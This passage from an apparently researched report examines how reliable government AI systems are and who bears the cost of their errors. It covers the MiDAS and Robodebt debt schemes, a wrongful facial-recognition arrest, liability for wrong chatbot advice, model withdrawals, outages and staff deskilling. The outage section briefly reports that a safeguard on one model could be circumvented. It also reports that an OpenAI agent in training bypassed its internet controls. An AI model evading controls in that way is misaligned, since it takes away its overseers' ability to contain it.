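The marking has to match as well. GOV.UK Chat's graders fail an answer that leaves out part of what the user needs. If an agency marked phone calls only on whether the employee said anything false, the staff would have an easier test. Marking staff by GOV.UK Chat's standard might lower their scores considerably, which would support Murray's claim. Blind marking would also require written transcripts of the calls.

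Counting only the answers people receive also understates the value of chatbots, because it ignores people who get no answer. Suppose a phone line picks up 40 of every 100 calls and gets three-quarters of them right. Thirty callers get a correct answer, 10 get a wrong one and 60 get nothing. On the earlier assumptions, GOV.UK Chat would give 79 correct answers, 9 wrong or incomplete ones and 12 refusals. It would help more than twice as many people while misleading about the same number. This is a strong case for the chatbot if its errors are no more harmful than the staff's and people can still reach someone when it doesn't answer.

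Without a chatbot, many users would search the website and read the guidance themselves rather than phone a helpline. According to the technical record, the alternatives are GOV.UK's search and navigation, and early users found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing but only comparable to search. A parent who would have read about the £100,000 limit on the official page is worse off if a chatbot tells them there is no limit, however poor the helpline is.

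Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* points out that a model can also outperform a person on a particular measure while the service around it becomes less reliable. An agency could test the whole service by giving people realistic problems and randomly assigning each person to the chatbot, the phone line or the website. Markers would judge each person's decision, such as whether a landlord registered for the right scheme, and count those who gave up. The GOV.UK team has already run a similar test in which 99 people each attempted five timed tasks. The same method could record whether people reached the right conclusion as well as how long they took.

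### After an answer becomes public

Publicity can lead an agency to correct an error quickly but too narrowly. If engineers wrote a special response to Neidle's exact question, a parent who worded it differently could still get the wrong answer. The Government Digital Service says it can't make fixes for specific questions, because its chatbot covers so many pages and every improvement has to work across all of them. This policy is sound engineering, but it may leave a known error in place until a broader improvement is ready. Meanwhile, the chatbot could send every question about the affected scheme to the official page.

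America.gov, the American government's chatbot, changed much faster. On its first day, 29 September 2026, it answered a question about voter fraud by saying that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome of the 2020 presidential election, which President Trump wrongly claims to have won. When asked the same question the next day, it said that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still contradicted Trump's claim about record inflation under his predecessor. It is unclear whether officials had changed its settings, and the White House said only that updates would continue.

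A chatbot can decline a question for reasons unrelated to doubt about the answer. A test that scored only the answers it gave would not detect a change in which questions it declines. To detect such a change, outside testers would have to ask the same questions every day and record the refusals. The agency could make this easier by publishing a dated list of the subjects its chatbot declines to discuss, with the reason for each.

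## Wrong decisions about individuals, and who bears the loss

A bad answer from a chatbot mainly harms people who rely on it. An enforcement system can harm people who never used it, because the agency may act first and leave them to show that the decision was wrong. Michigan's unemployment fraud system and Australia's Robodebt scheme are two of the best-documented examples. Both used fixed, human-written rules and no language model, so only some of their failures are relevant to newer systems.

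### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's MiDAS system decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. It compared the weeks a person claimed with the wages employers reported. Those wages often covered a whole quarter, and the agency spread them evenly across the weeks. Suppose a roofer earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other seven. This method would give him $500 for every week, so he would appear to have worked while claiming.

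According to the claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account he no longer checked, and recorded a finding of fraud if he didn't reply within ten days. A federal appeals court took this account as true because the case had not gone to trial. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so a $1,000 overpayment could become a $5,000 debt before interest. The agency could collect the debt from his wages and tax refunds.

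Many people couldn't easily contest the finding. In April 2016, the state auditor reported that the agency had to explain better why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Poor notices also kept people from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

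Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed all its fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015, which involved 49,910 people. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for cases that nobody had appealed.

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
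| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the total, so an agency that judged MiDAS by appeals alone would have seen very few of its errors.

In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid and still owed money, but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The reversal rate also depends on which cases the agency counts. The widely quoted 93% comes from an early review of some of the cases, described in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Nearly half of the findings that an investigator had handled were also reversed. This lower rate may show that human review helped, or these cases may have been different to begin with.

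The burden of proof made much of the difference. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in May 2017, about halfway through the review, findings based on averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so the agency now reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often didn't. Most of the agency's cases failed once the missing weekly figures counted against it rather than against the claimant, as they had originally.

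Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later began refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue for damages, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

### Robodebt

Australia's scheme made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held their income for the year. The government divided the annual figure by 26 and looked for differences between the result and the earnings people had reported. Suppose a student earned A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. Her average would be A$750 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$750 in every fortnight she claimed.

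An expert witness to the later public inquiry explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. That is unlikely for people who don't work standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The person then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Some people couldn't respond because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme was supposed to exclude or help vulnerable people, but staff inconsistently applied the markers that identified them, and the markers often lapsed. The government recovered money through repayments, debt collectors and deductions from tax refunds, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025).

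Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging, but each ruling settled only one person's debt. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people had no precedent to cite.

*Accountability and justice*, a 2022 report from a Senate inquiry, estimates that the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. It pursued roughly 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, or about A$2,000 each. The government that took office in 2022 counts more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

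The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019. The following year it decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The number of cancelled debts isn't an error count, because some of these people may have received too much, and the government couldn't show which ones without their fortnightly earnings.

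Compensation took much longer. A 2021 settlement provided A$112 million for interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Evidence from the royal commission then led to an appeal and a further A$475 million. Beach (2026) approved that sum in June in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". The A$475 million would come to about A$1,100 each if divided equally among 433,000 people. Payments should start before the end of 2026, seven years after the government stopped relying on averages alone.

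TRT World puts the total cost of repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to include debts the government cancelled but never collected.

### Which failures carry over to language models

An agency could use a language model to flag claims and still treat silence as guilt and collect the money before a hearing. An honest claimant would then be in the same position as under these older systems. The model would also make notices easier to write, so the agency could make more accusations without giving claimants more time to answer them.

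The central error was a rule, the averaging formula, which a lawyer could have read and objected to before launch. After launch, the agency could search its records for every case that used the formula and correct them together. By contrast, a language model's reasons for flagging a claim may vary from case to case, and running the same claim again may produce a different answer. To find everyone affected by an error, an agency would need to have kept each input and output, along with the version of the model that produced it.

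Language models also introduce faults that neither system had. A model summarising a case file could invent a job or leave out the claimant's explanation, whereas MiDAS drew wrong conclusions from real wage data.

AI models might also prevent some errors. A model can read a scanned payslip or a letter that says "I only worked until March", which fixed rules handle badly. This would help only if the agency used the information. Robodebt's designers accepted income averages as proof, and reading payslips more accurately would not have changed that.

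### A face match and 163 days in jail

A more recent American case involved a system that learned from data, though it also wasn't a language model. In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake military ID withdrew thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo on a fake ID through Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures collected from the internet. The search returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

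Reports that she spent about four months in jail cover only her time in jail in Tennessee. This timeline combines the accounts in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* and Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | A North Dakota judge signs the arrest warrant |
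| 14 July | Officers arrest Lipps in Tennessee |
| 20 October | Tennessee tells the North Dakota sheriff's office that she is ready for transport |
| 31 October | She first appears in court in North Dakota |
| 5 December | The Fargo detective learns that she is in the local jail |
| 12 December | Prosecutors tell him that the defence has evidence in her favour |
| 19 December | Police interview her for the first time |
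| 24 December | The jail releases her, a day after the judge, prosecutor and detective agree to drop the charges |

She spent 163 days in custody, though the face match may not be the reason for all of them. Court records link part of the Tennessee detention to unrelated probation violations, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Fargo police say they can't tell whether those violations or the extradition process kept her there.

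The main check officers are known to have made was a visual comparison. A Fargo detective looked at her driving licence and social media photos and judged that her face, build and hair matched the woman in the bank's footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. This added little independent evidence, because the software had selected her from a vast number of people for her resemblance to the photo. A person comparing the pictures would probably see that resemblance even if she was innocent.

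According to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*, Fargo's police chief at the time said the detectives had also wrongly assumed that West Fargo had run the surveillance photos as well as the ID photo in its search. A match to the photo on a forged card is evidence of whose picture is on the card, but someone still has to show that the same person was in the bank.

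Nobody from the department contacted Lipps before the arrest. Her lawyers say they have seen no sign that officers checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota. Bank records obtained by her defence lawyer showed purchases in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union told A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026) that police also had the offender's fingerprints and DNA. The city says the detective did investigate further. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, it maintains that officers used other methods alongside the match, but reports of its court filing don't identify any method that connected Lipps to the banks.

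The Fargo Police Department had no written policy on face matching at the time. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) now treats a match only as a lead and forbids arrests based solely on it. A supervisor must also confirm that independent evidence supports the match before the case goes to a prosecutor. But the policy lists reviewing social media accounts as one way to confirm someone's identity, and the detective had already looked at Lipps's accounts. A stricter rule would require evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as proof that the suspect was in the state.

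Lipps says she lost her rented home, her car and her dog while in jail. Local defence lawyers paid for a hotel when she got out, and a charity arranged her journey home, according to Futurism's *AI Mistake Throws Innocent Grandmother in Jail for Nearly Six Months*. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that strangers had donated $72,000 by the end of March 2026. She sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September. In Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (2026), her lawyer says the authorities never formally cleared her. They have kept the option of charging her again.

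Her claim will be hard to win because so many people took part. West Fargo ran the search, a Fargo detective relied on it, a prosecutor applied for the warrant, and a judge approved it. FindLaw points out that this complicates liability. American law generally shields an officer from personal damages unless he violated a clearly established right. A city is liable only if its own policy, custom or lack of training caused the violation, so Fargo's admission that it had no written policy or in-house training could help her.

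### When someone follows wrong official advice

People who rely on bad advice from the government may have no legal right to what an official promised. The leading American case is *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder on a disability pension, wanted to earn extra money driving a school bus and asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing the pension. Staff told him the old limit and gave him an out-of-date form, although Congress had tightened the rule four years earlier. He earned too much and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

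The Supreme Court ruled against Richmond, seven to two. Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only as Congress has authorised by law. Congress had not authorised a pension for someone with his earnings, so an official's mistake couldn't create one. The Court also worried that a different rule would invite fraud and endless litigation, and that agencies might respond by giving less advice.

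The Court didn't decide whether official misconduct could ever bind the government in cases that involve no payment. But its reasoning doesn't depend on the source of the advice, so someone who followed a federal chatbot would probably do no better than Richmond. Suing for damages is also difficult, because the statute that allows negligence claims against the federal government excludes those based on misrepresentation.

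American tax law requires the IRS to cancel a penalty caused by its own wrong written advice if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing, supplied accurate information and reasonably relied on the answer. If someone underpays by $5,000 and faces a 20% penalty, the rule can save her $1,000, but she still owes the $5,000 in tax and usually interest.

That protection may not extend to automated answers. The IRS warns users of its Interactive Tax Assistant, an online question-and-answer tool, that the tool's results don't count as written advice under this rule. A taxpayer can still ask for relief by arguing that she acted reasonably and in good faith. The IRS has said since 2021 that reliance on its website's FAQs can support such a request. A saved chatbot answer might also help, but the taxpayer would have to argue that it should.

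### Britain and Canada

British courts sometimes hold a public body to a promise. In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal stopped a health authority from closing a home after it had promised a severely disabled woman that she could live there for life. The promise has to be clear and unqualified, and courts won't usually order an agency to exceed its legal powers. The parent who asked GOV.UK Chat about childcare therefore couldn't use its answer to remove the £100,000 limit. The chatbot's reminder to check its answers would also help the government argue that it had promised nothing.

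The doctrine can protect people from having to repay money, though. The law lets the Department for Work and Pensions recover universal credit that it overpaid by mistake, but in 2023 the High Court ruled that the department couldn't reclaim about £8,600 from a woman after assuring her that she was entitled to it.

British tax penalties for errors in a return apply only if the taxpayer was careless or acted deliberately, so someone who reasonably relied on official guidance can usually avoid a penalty but still owes the tax. For other losses, they could sue for negligent advice or complain to an ombudsman. A complaint is free, but the government can reject the ombudsman's recommendations. It did so in December 2024, when it refused to compensate women it had told too late about changes to their state pension age.

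Canadian courts are less willing than British ones to enforce an agency's promise of a particular outcome, and they won't let such a promise override a clear statute. Other laws provide some relief. The tax agency can waive penalties and interest, and the government can forgive the tax itself in exceptional cases. More usefully, the Canada Pension Plan requires the minister to take steps to put anyone who lost a benefit because of wrong advice in the position they would have been in without that advice.

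### The airline that had to pay

Private companies have fewer defences. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page that said the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

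Air Canada argued it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot and that Moffatt could have checked the linked page. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and a customer had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 for the fare difference, plus interest and fees, about C$812 in all.

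The decision doesn't bind other courts or show that a government would lose. No law stopped Air Canada from giving Moffatt the cheaper fare, whereas Richmond wanted a payment that Congress had ruled out. But the tribunal's view of the link applies equally to a government chatbot, whose users shouldn't bear the whole loss just because they didn't check its answer.

### Who should pay for the errors

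Governments have good reasons to limit their liability. If an official's mistake could entitle someone to a benefit, staff could change the law by accident or to help a friend. The government would also treat two families with the same income differently because only one had asked the chatbot. Taxpayers, who didn't choose the system either, pay for any compensation.

The case for making the agency pay is that it chose the system and can measure, limit and insure against its errors, while a claimant cannot. If the claimant bears the loss, the agency has less reason to prevent it. Michigan and Australia both collected money from people for years before refunding it, so people with little money bore the loss in the meantime.

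Much of the conflict disappears if compensation restores what the person would have had with correct advice. The mother who missed a 30-day deadline because a chatbot gave her last year's limit was otherwise entitled to the benefit, so accepting her certificate late costs the state only what it would have owed her anyway. A parent who earned too much for childcare support has a weaker claim to the support itself, unless she can show that correct advice would have led her to pay more into a pension and stay under the limit. Neither of them should pay a penalty for following the advice.

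Cost is a weaker objection to compensation than it appears. In the earlier benefits example, a wrong answer cost claimants £200 on average and a referral cost the office £8. Suppose the chatbot answers a million questions a year and gets 2% wrong. Compensating everyone in full would cost £4 million, while referring every question would cost £8 million. The office would still save up to £4 million, less the cost of running the chatbot and handling claims. If compensation would wipe out the savings, the office is saving money only by leaving claimants to pay for the errors.

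Saved conversations also weaken the worry about false claims. Richmond's case depended on what staff had told him in an office, which is often hard to prove. A chatbot can keep an exact record of the question and the answer. The Court's concern that agencies would give less advice still partly applies, since a cautious office might make its chatbot decline to answer too often.

### Remedies for people with little time or money

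The most useful remedies require nothing from the person harmed. An agency that finds a fault can identify everyone affected, correct their records and return their money without waiting for appeals. Michigan's review reached tens of thousands of people who had never challenged their findings. Australia's later settlement, by contrast, required people to register, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who had moved, or who no longer trusted the agency's letters, could easily have missed out.

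Preventing the loss is better still. An agency can wait to collect a disputed debt until an independent reviewer has examined the evidence. It can also refuse to treat silence as an admission, and have a person speak to the claimant before it alleges fraud. Waiting would leave some real debts unpaid for longer, but that usually does less harm to the state than an eviction does to an honest family.

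Agencies could automatically waive penalties when the record shows that a person followed a wrong official answer, and extend any deadline the answer misstated. A waiver that requires a legal argument will mostly help people who can afford an adviser. Agencies should also give users a dated copy of each answer.

Courts help people harmed by wrong decisions when someone else does the legal work. Lipps needed a defence lawyer to obtain bank records that police could have sought before the arrest. Class actions spread the cost of lawyers over many people, but the Robodebt class action has run since 2019. Moffatt used an online tribunal designed for people without lawyers, which suits a loss of a few hundred dollars. A similar tribunal for government chatbots would need a law that lets it order compensation.

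Compensation can also cause new problems for people on low incomes, because a lump sum may reduce their benefits or go to older debts. Australia plans to exempt the new Robodebt payments from tax, income tests and recovery of older debts, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Without such an exemption, the government could take back part of the compensation it paid to people it had wrongly charged.

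## Outages, withdrawn models and lost staff capacity

People can lose money when a system gives them no answer as well as when it gives them a wrong one. If the benefits chatbot goes down on the last evening for sending a school certificate, a mother who relies on it may miss the deadline, as she would if it had told her the wrong date.

### What an availability figure allows

Availability is the share of time in which people can use a system. The table applies it to a year of 8,760 hours.

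| Availability | Downtime allowed in a year |
|---|---|
| 99% | 87.6 hours, or about 3.7 days |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes |

A supplier's availability figure usually covers only the supplier's part of the service. If a chatbot needs a model, a search index and a login service, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, the chatbot is available about 99.7% of the time and is down for about 26 hours a year.

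The timing of outages matters more than the total hours lost. Suppose an office receives 500,000 questions a year. If it loses 8.8 hours in short breaks spread evenly over the year, about 500 questions go unanswered. If it loses the same 8.8 hours on the last day for renewing claims, when 5% of the year's questions arrive, 25,000 go unanswered. Heavy traffic can itself overload a system, so an outage on such a day is a realistic risk. The share of attempted questions that were answered is therefore a more useful measure for the office than the share of hours the system was running.

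An enemy may choose when a military system fails. A missile warning system with 99.99% availability is down for only about 53 minutes a year, but that average gives little assurance if an attacker can jam the system just before firing.

### Models withdrawn by order

Availability guarantees mostly deal with breakdowns. The best-documented losses of 2026 came from government orders instead.

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, President Trump ordered agencies to remove the company's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to do so. A 6 March Pentagon memo set a 180-day limit and offered exemptions only for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

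Claude was the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, and staff had built a good deal around it. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the effects in the first weeks. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Developers faced losing the agents they had made to sift data. Palantir, which runs the Maven intelligence and targeting platform, had to replace Claude and rebuild parts of its software. Some staff put off giving up Claude, partly because they expected the two sides to settle.

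Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that the move was about 90% complete and that Maven had switched months earlier. But people who spoke to the BBC said the department was still using Claude in late September, including through Maven and in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. On 5 October, more than seven months after the order, an official said that all use had ended.

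A contractor's chief executive had told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Either that estimate was too pessimistic or the department shortened its checks. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster. Another contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Neither remark measures how often the replacements are wrong.

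Civilian agencies moved faster. The table combines information from FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* and The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026).

| Agency | Use of Claude | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | General staff use | Lost access at once. Managers pointed staff to ChatGPT and Gemini |
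| Treasury | Coding, by about 100 engineers | Moved to rival tools "easily", according to a spokesman |
| Office of Personnel Management | Drafting and summaries, in an early trial | Stopped, with no expected effect on its work |
| State Department | Staff chatbot | Switched to an OpenAI model |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned | No clear substitute in March |

Agencies had little reason to publicize harm from a presidential order, so their accounts may be too positive, though they are still plausible. A programmer can switch from one general assistant to another in an afternoon, but an office that has built agents and automated steps around a particular model has to rebuild and retest them.

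The next withdrawal came without warning. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from two new models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it cut off every user of Fable 5 and of Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected organisations.

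Fable 5 returned on 1 July after about 18 days offline. A service with 99.9% availability would take about 49 years to accumulate that much downtime. But Anthropic had released both models only three days before the order, and its older models kept working, so few organisations can have come to depend on the new ones.

Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) lost access to Mythos 5, according to two unnamed people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). An official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had also lost Mythos. The agency may have kept earlier versions, and it was using a Mythos model experimentally in August. In all these cases, the accounts describe government staff losing a tool and don't mention any member of the public losing a service.

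Suppliers can also suspend their models on their own initiative. In September OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, after an agent in training bypassed its internet controls. Inference means running a finished model. The Associated Press reported the step as a pause in training, and it isn't clear that any government customer lost a product. If such a pause did reach customers, a benefits office's chatbot might keep answering questions while the office's AI agents could no longer open records or send letters.

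The White House's June rule barring suppliers from disabling military AI could cover such a pause, but it doesn't protect an agency from its own government's orders, which caused every confirmed loss above.

### When the model changes but the service stays up

StateChat, the State Department's chatbot, kept running when the department replaced its Claude model with GPT-4.1, but the new model's training data ended in May 2024. That was 13 months behind the Claude model, according to Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026). Bashar al-Assad fell from power in Syria in December 2024. A diplomat who asked the new model about Syria's president without giving it any documents could therefore get the wrong name, and availability figures would not show the error.

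State's staff could at least find out about the change, but a supplier can also alter a model and keep its name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave GPT-4 the same programming problems in March and June 2023. The share of answers that worked exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June answers worked. The model had become better at programming, but any software that passed its output straight to another program would still have broken. The model is old, but a benefits system that expects a date in a fixed place could fail the same way today.

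Anthropic also changed Fable 5 before restoring it, adding a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the requests the filter blocks, and the user gets a notice. An agency that tested Fable 5 in early June would have to test it again in July, even if the underlying model was identical.

An agency can avoid silent changes to the model by having its software always call one dated release. Its test results then stay relevant for longer, and if a claimant complains in October about an answer from May, staff can try to reproduce it on the same model. The drawbacks grow with time, because known faults remain and the model's knowledge becomes outdated. NASA's list of AI uses for 2025 still named Claude Sonnet 3.5, which dates from 2024. Suppliers eventually retire old releases, so the agency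 will have to switch on the supplier's timetable. Staying on one release also doesn't prevent changes to filters, search software or standing instructions.

An agency that runs a model on its own computers can keep it as long as it likes, but it has to pay for the machines and for people to maintain them.

Power over updates also mattered in Anthropic's court case. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court gave weight to the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. The government had already dropped its claim that the company could manipulate its special version after deployment. Any supplier that trains and updates its own model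 has the same power, so replacing Anthropic only moved this risk to other companies. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the administration urged the full court in November not to rehear the case. Because the case was still open then, agencies planning a replacement can't be sure it is permanent.

### Many agencies on one model

Suppose 20 agencies each run a chatbot that is down 1% of the time. If each uses a different supplier and the failures are independent, three or more will be down together for about nine hours a year. If all 20 use the same model and it causes all their downtime, all 20 will be down together for 88 hours a year. The total downtime is the same, but in the second case citizens can't reach any of the agencies by chatbot, and no agency can take another's calls.

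American agencies may be fairly close to the second case. FedScoop read the 2025 lists of AI uses from 20 agencies and found that roughly half named Claude or Anthropic, which it considers an undercount because many entries don't name a model. One presidential order therefore affected all of them at once, and several then moved to the same few rivals. If a supplier with most of the market fails, its customers may all turn to the next supplier at the same time, which may not have the computing capacity to serve them.

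A government service can also lose its model because of another country's decision. GOV.UK Chat writes its answers with a Claude model, though nothing suggests it used either of the suspended ones. If the US order in June had covered every Claude model, Britain might have had to replace the model or close the chatbot. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) urges European states to make controlling such dependence a priority.

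Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. A second supplier helps a great deal if the two fail independently. If each is available 99% of the time, both would be down at the same time for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each one's downtime comes from a shared cloud provider, this rises to about nine and a half hours. The second model also needs its own instructions and tests. StateChat already supported several models, which made the switch quick, but its users still got older information.

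### Whether anyone can still do the work

Staff are the last fallback when an AI system fails, but an agency may have laid them off to save money. Suppose an office gets 10,000 questions a day and each employee can answer 50. Without a chatbot, the office needs 200 employees. If a chatbot handles 8,000 of the questions, the office needs only 40. When the chatbot fails, those 40 can answer 2,000 questions a day, and the other 8,000 go unanswered. The office couldn't hire and train another 160 people during an 18-day suspension.

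The office could still protect the people with the most to lose. If 1,000 of the daily questions concern a deadline or a stopped payment, 40 staff can handle all of them, provided the office can identify those callers and will let the rest wait. It could also extend every deadline during the outage, which costs very little.

Some military units would find it hard to go back to human staff if their AI failed. The 18th Airborne Corps reportedly needed 2,000 fewer people for artillery targeting once it used AI, and it could hardly find that many trained replacements in the middle of a battle.

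Planning for the loss of a model tends to start late. Health and Human Services cut off access to Claude before telling its divisions to work out which systems depended on the model and what might replace it.

The Pentagon staff who returned to Excel show that the manual method still worked in March 2026. Government use of Claude began in 2024, so many of them had probably done the job without it recently. That experience will become less common. If an office replaces 15% of its staff each year, 56% of the people working there five years after a chatbot arrives will have joined since then, and they may never have learned the manual method.

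People who have already learned a skill can also get worse at it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall, but if most of it reflects lost skill, the doctors lost that skill within three months.

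An older study of pilots gives a better idea of which skills people lose. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots could mostly still handle the controls and scan the instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. Office work has no exact equivalent, but a caseworker might remember how to fill in a decision form while losing the ability to tell which rule applies.

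Regular practice without AI is the obvious defence against losing skills, but current incentives encourage staff to use it. One American official told Vincent that staff may not bring a product into the office unless they have put it through AI at least once, partly to make them learn. The same official could require each analyst to write one assessment a month without AI. Neither study establishes how much practice is enough, so someone would have to time and mark those assessments to see whether the analysts' skills are declining.

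## How reliability is measured and proved

A benefits office that allows its chatbot one wrong deadline in 1,000 answers has to check whether the chatbot stays within that limit. It has to decide what to measure, then examine enough cases to support its conclusion. The second step often takes far more work than the office might expect from a supplier's test results.

### What to measure besides accuracy

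The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues divides reliability into four dimensions and measures them with twelve scores, each from 0 to 1. The failures in this table are invented examples.

| Dimension | Question | A failure at a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | It approves a claim on Monday and rejects the same claim on Tuesday |
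| Robustness | Does it cope with new wording, changed data formats and faulty tools? | It understands "cancel my claim" but not "stop my benefit" |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to fail? | It is 90% confident in right and wrong decisions alike |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how much harm could that do? | It opens a file without checking who is asking |

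The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding a fact on the web or working through a spreadsheet. In τ-bench, the agent acts for an airline and deals with simulated customers who want refunds or new bookings. Each agent did every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

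**Consistency.** For a single task, outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that solves a task in four of five runs has p = 0.8, so it scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36. Three successes in five score only 0.04. Five in five score 1, but so do none in five, because the agent fails every time. The agent's overall score is the average across all tasks. If it scored 0.85, for example, it might have had one odd result in five on about 23% of the tasks and the same result every time on the rest.

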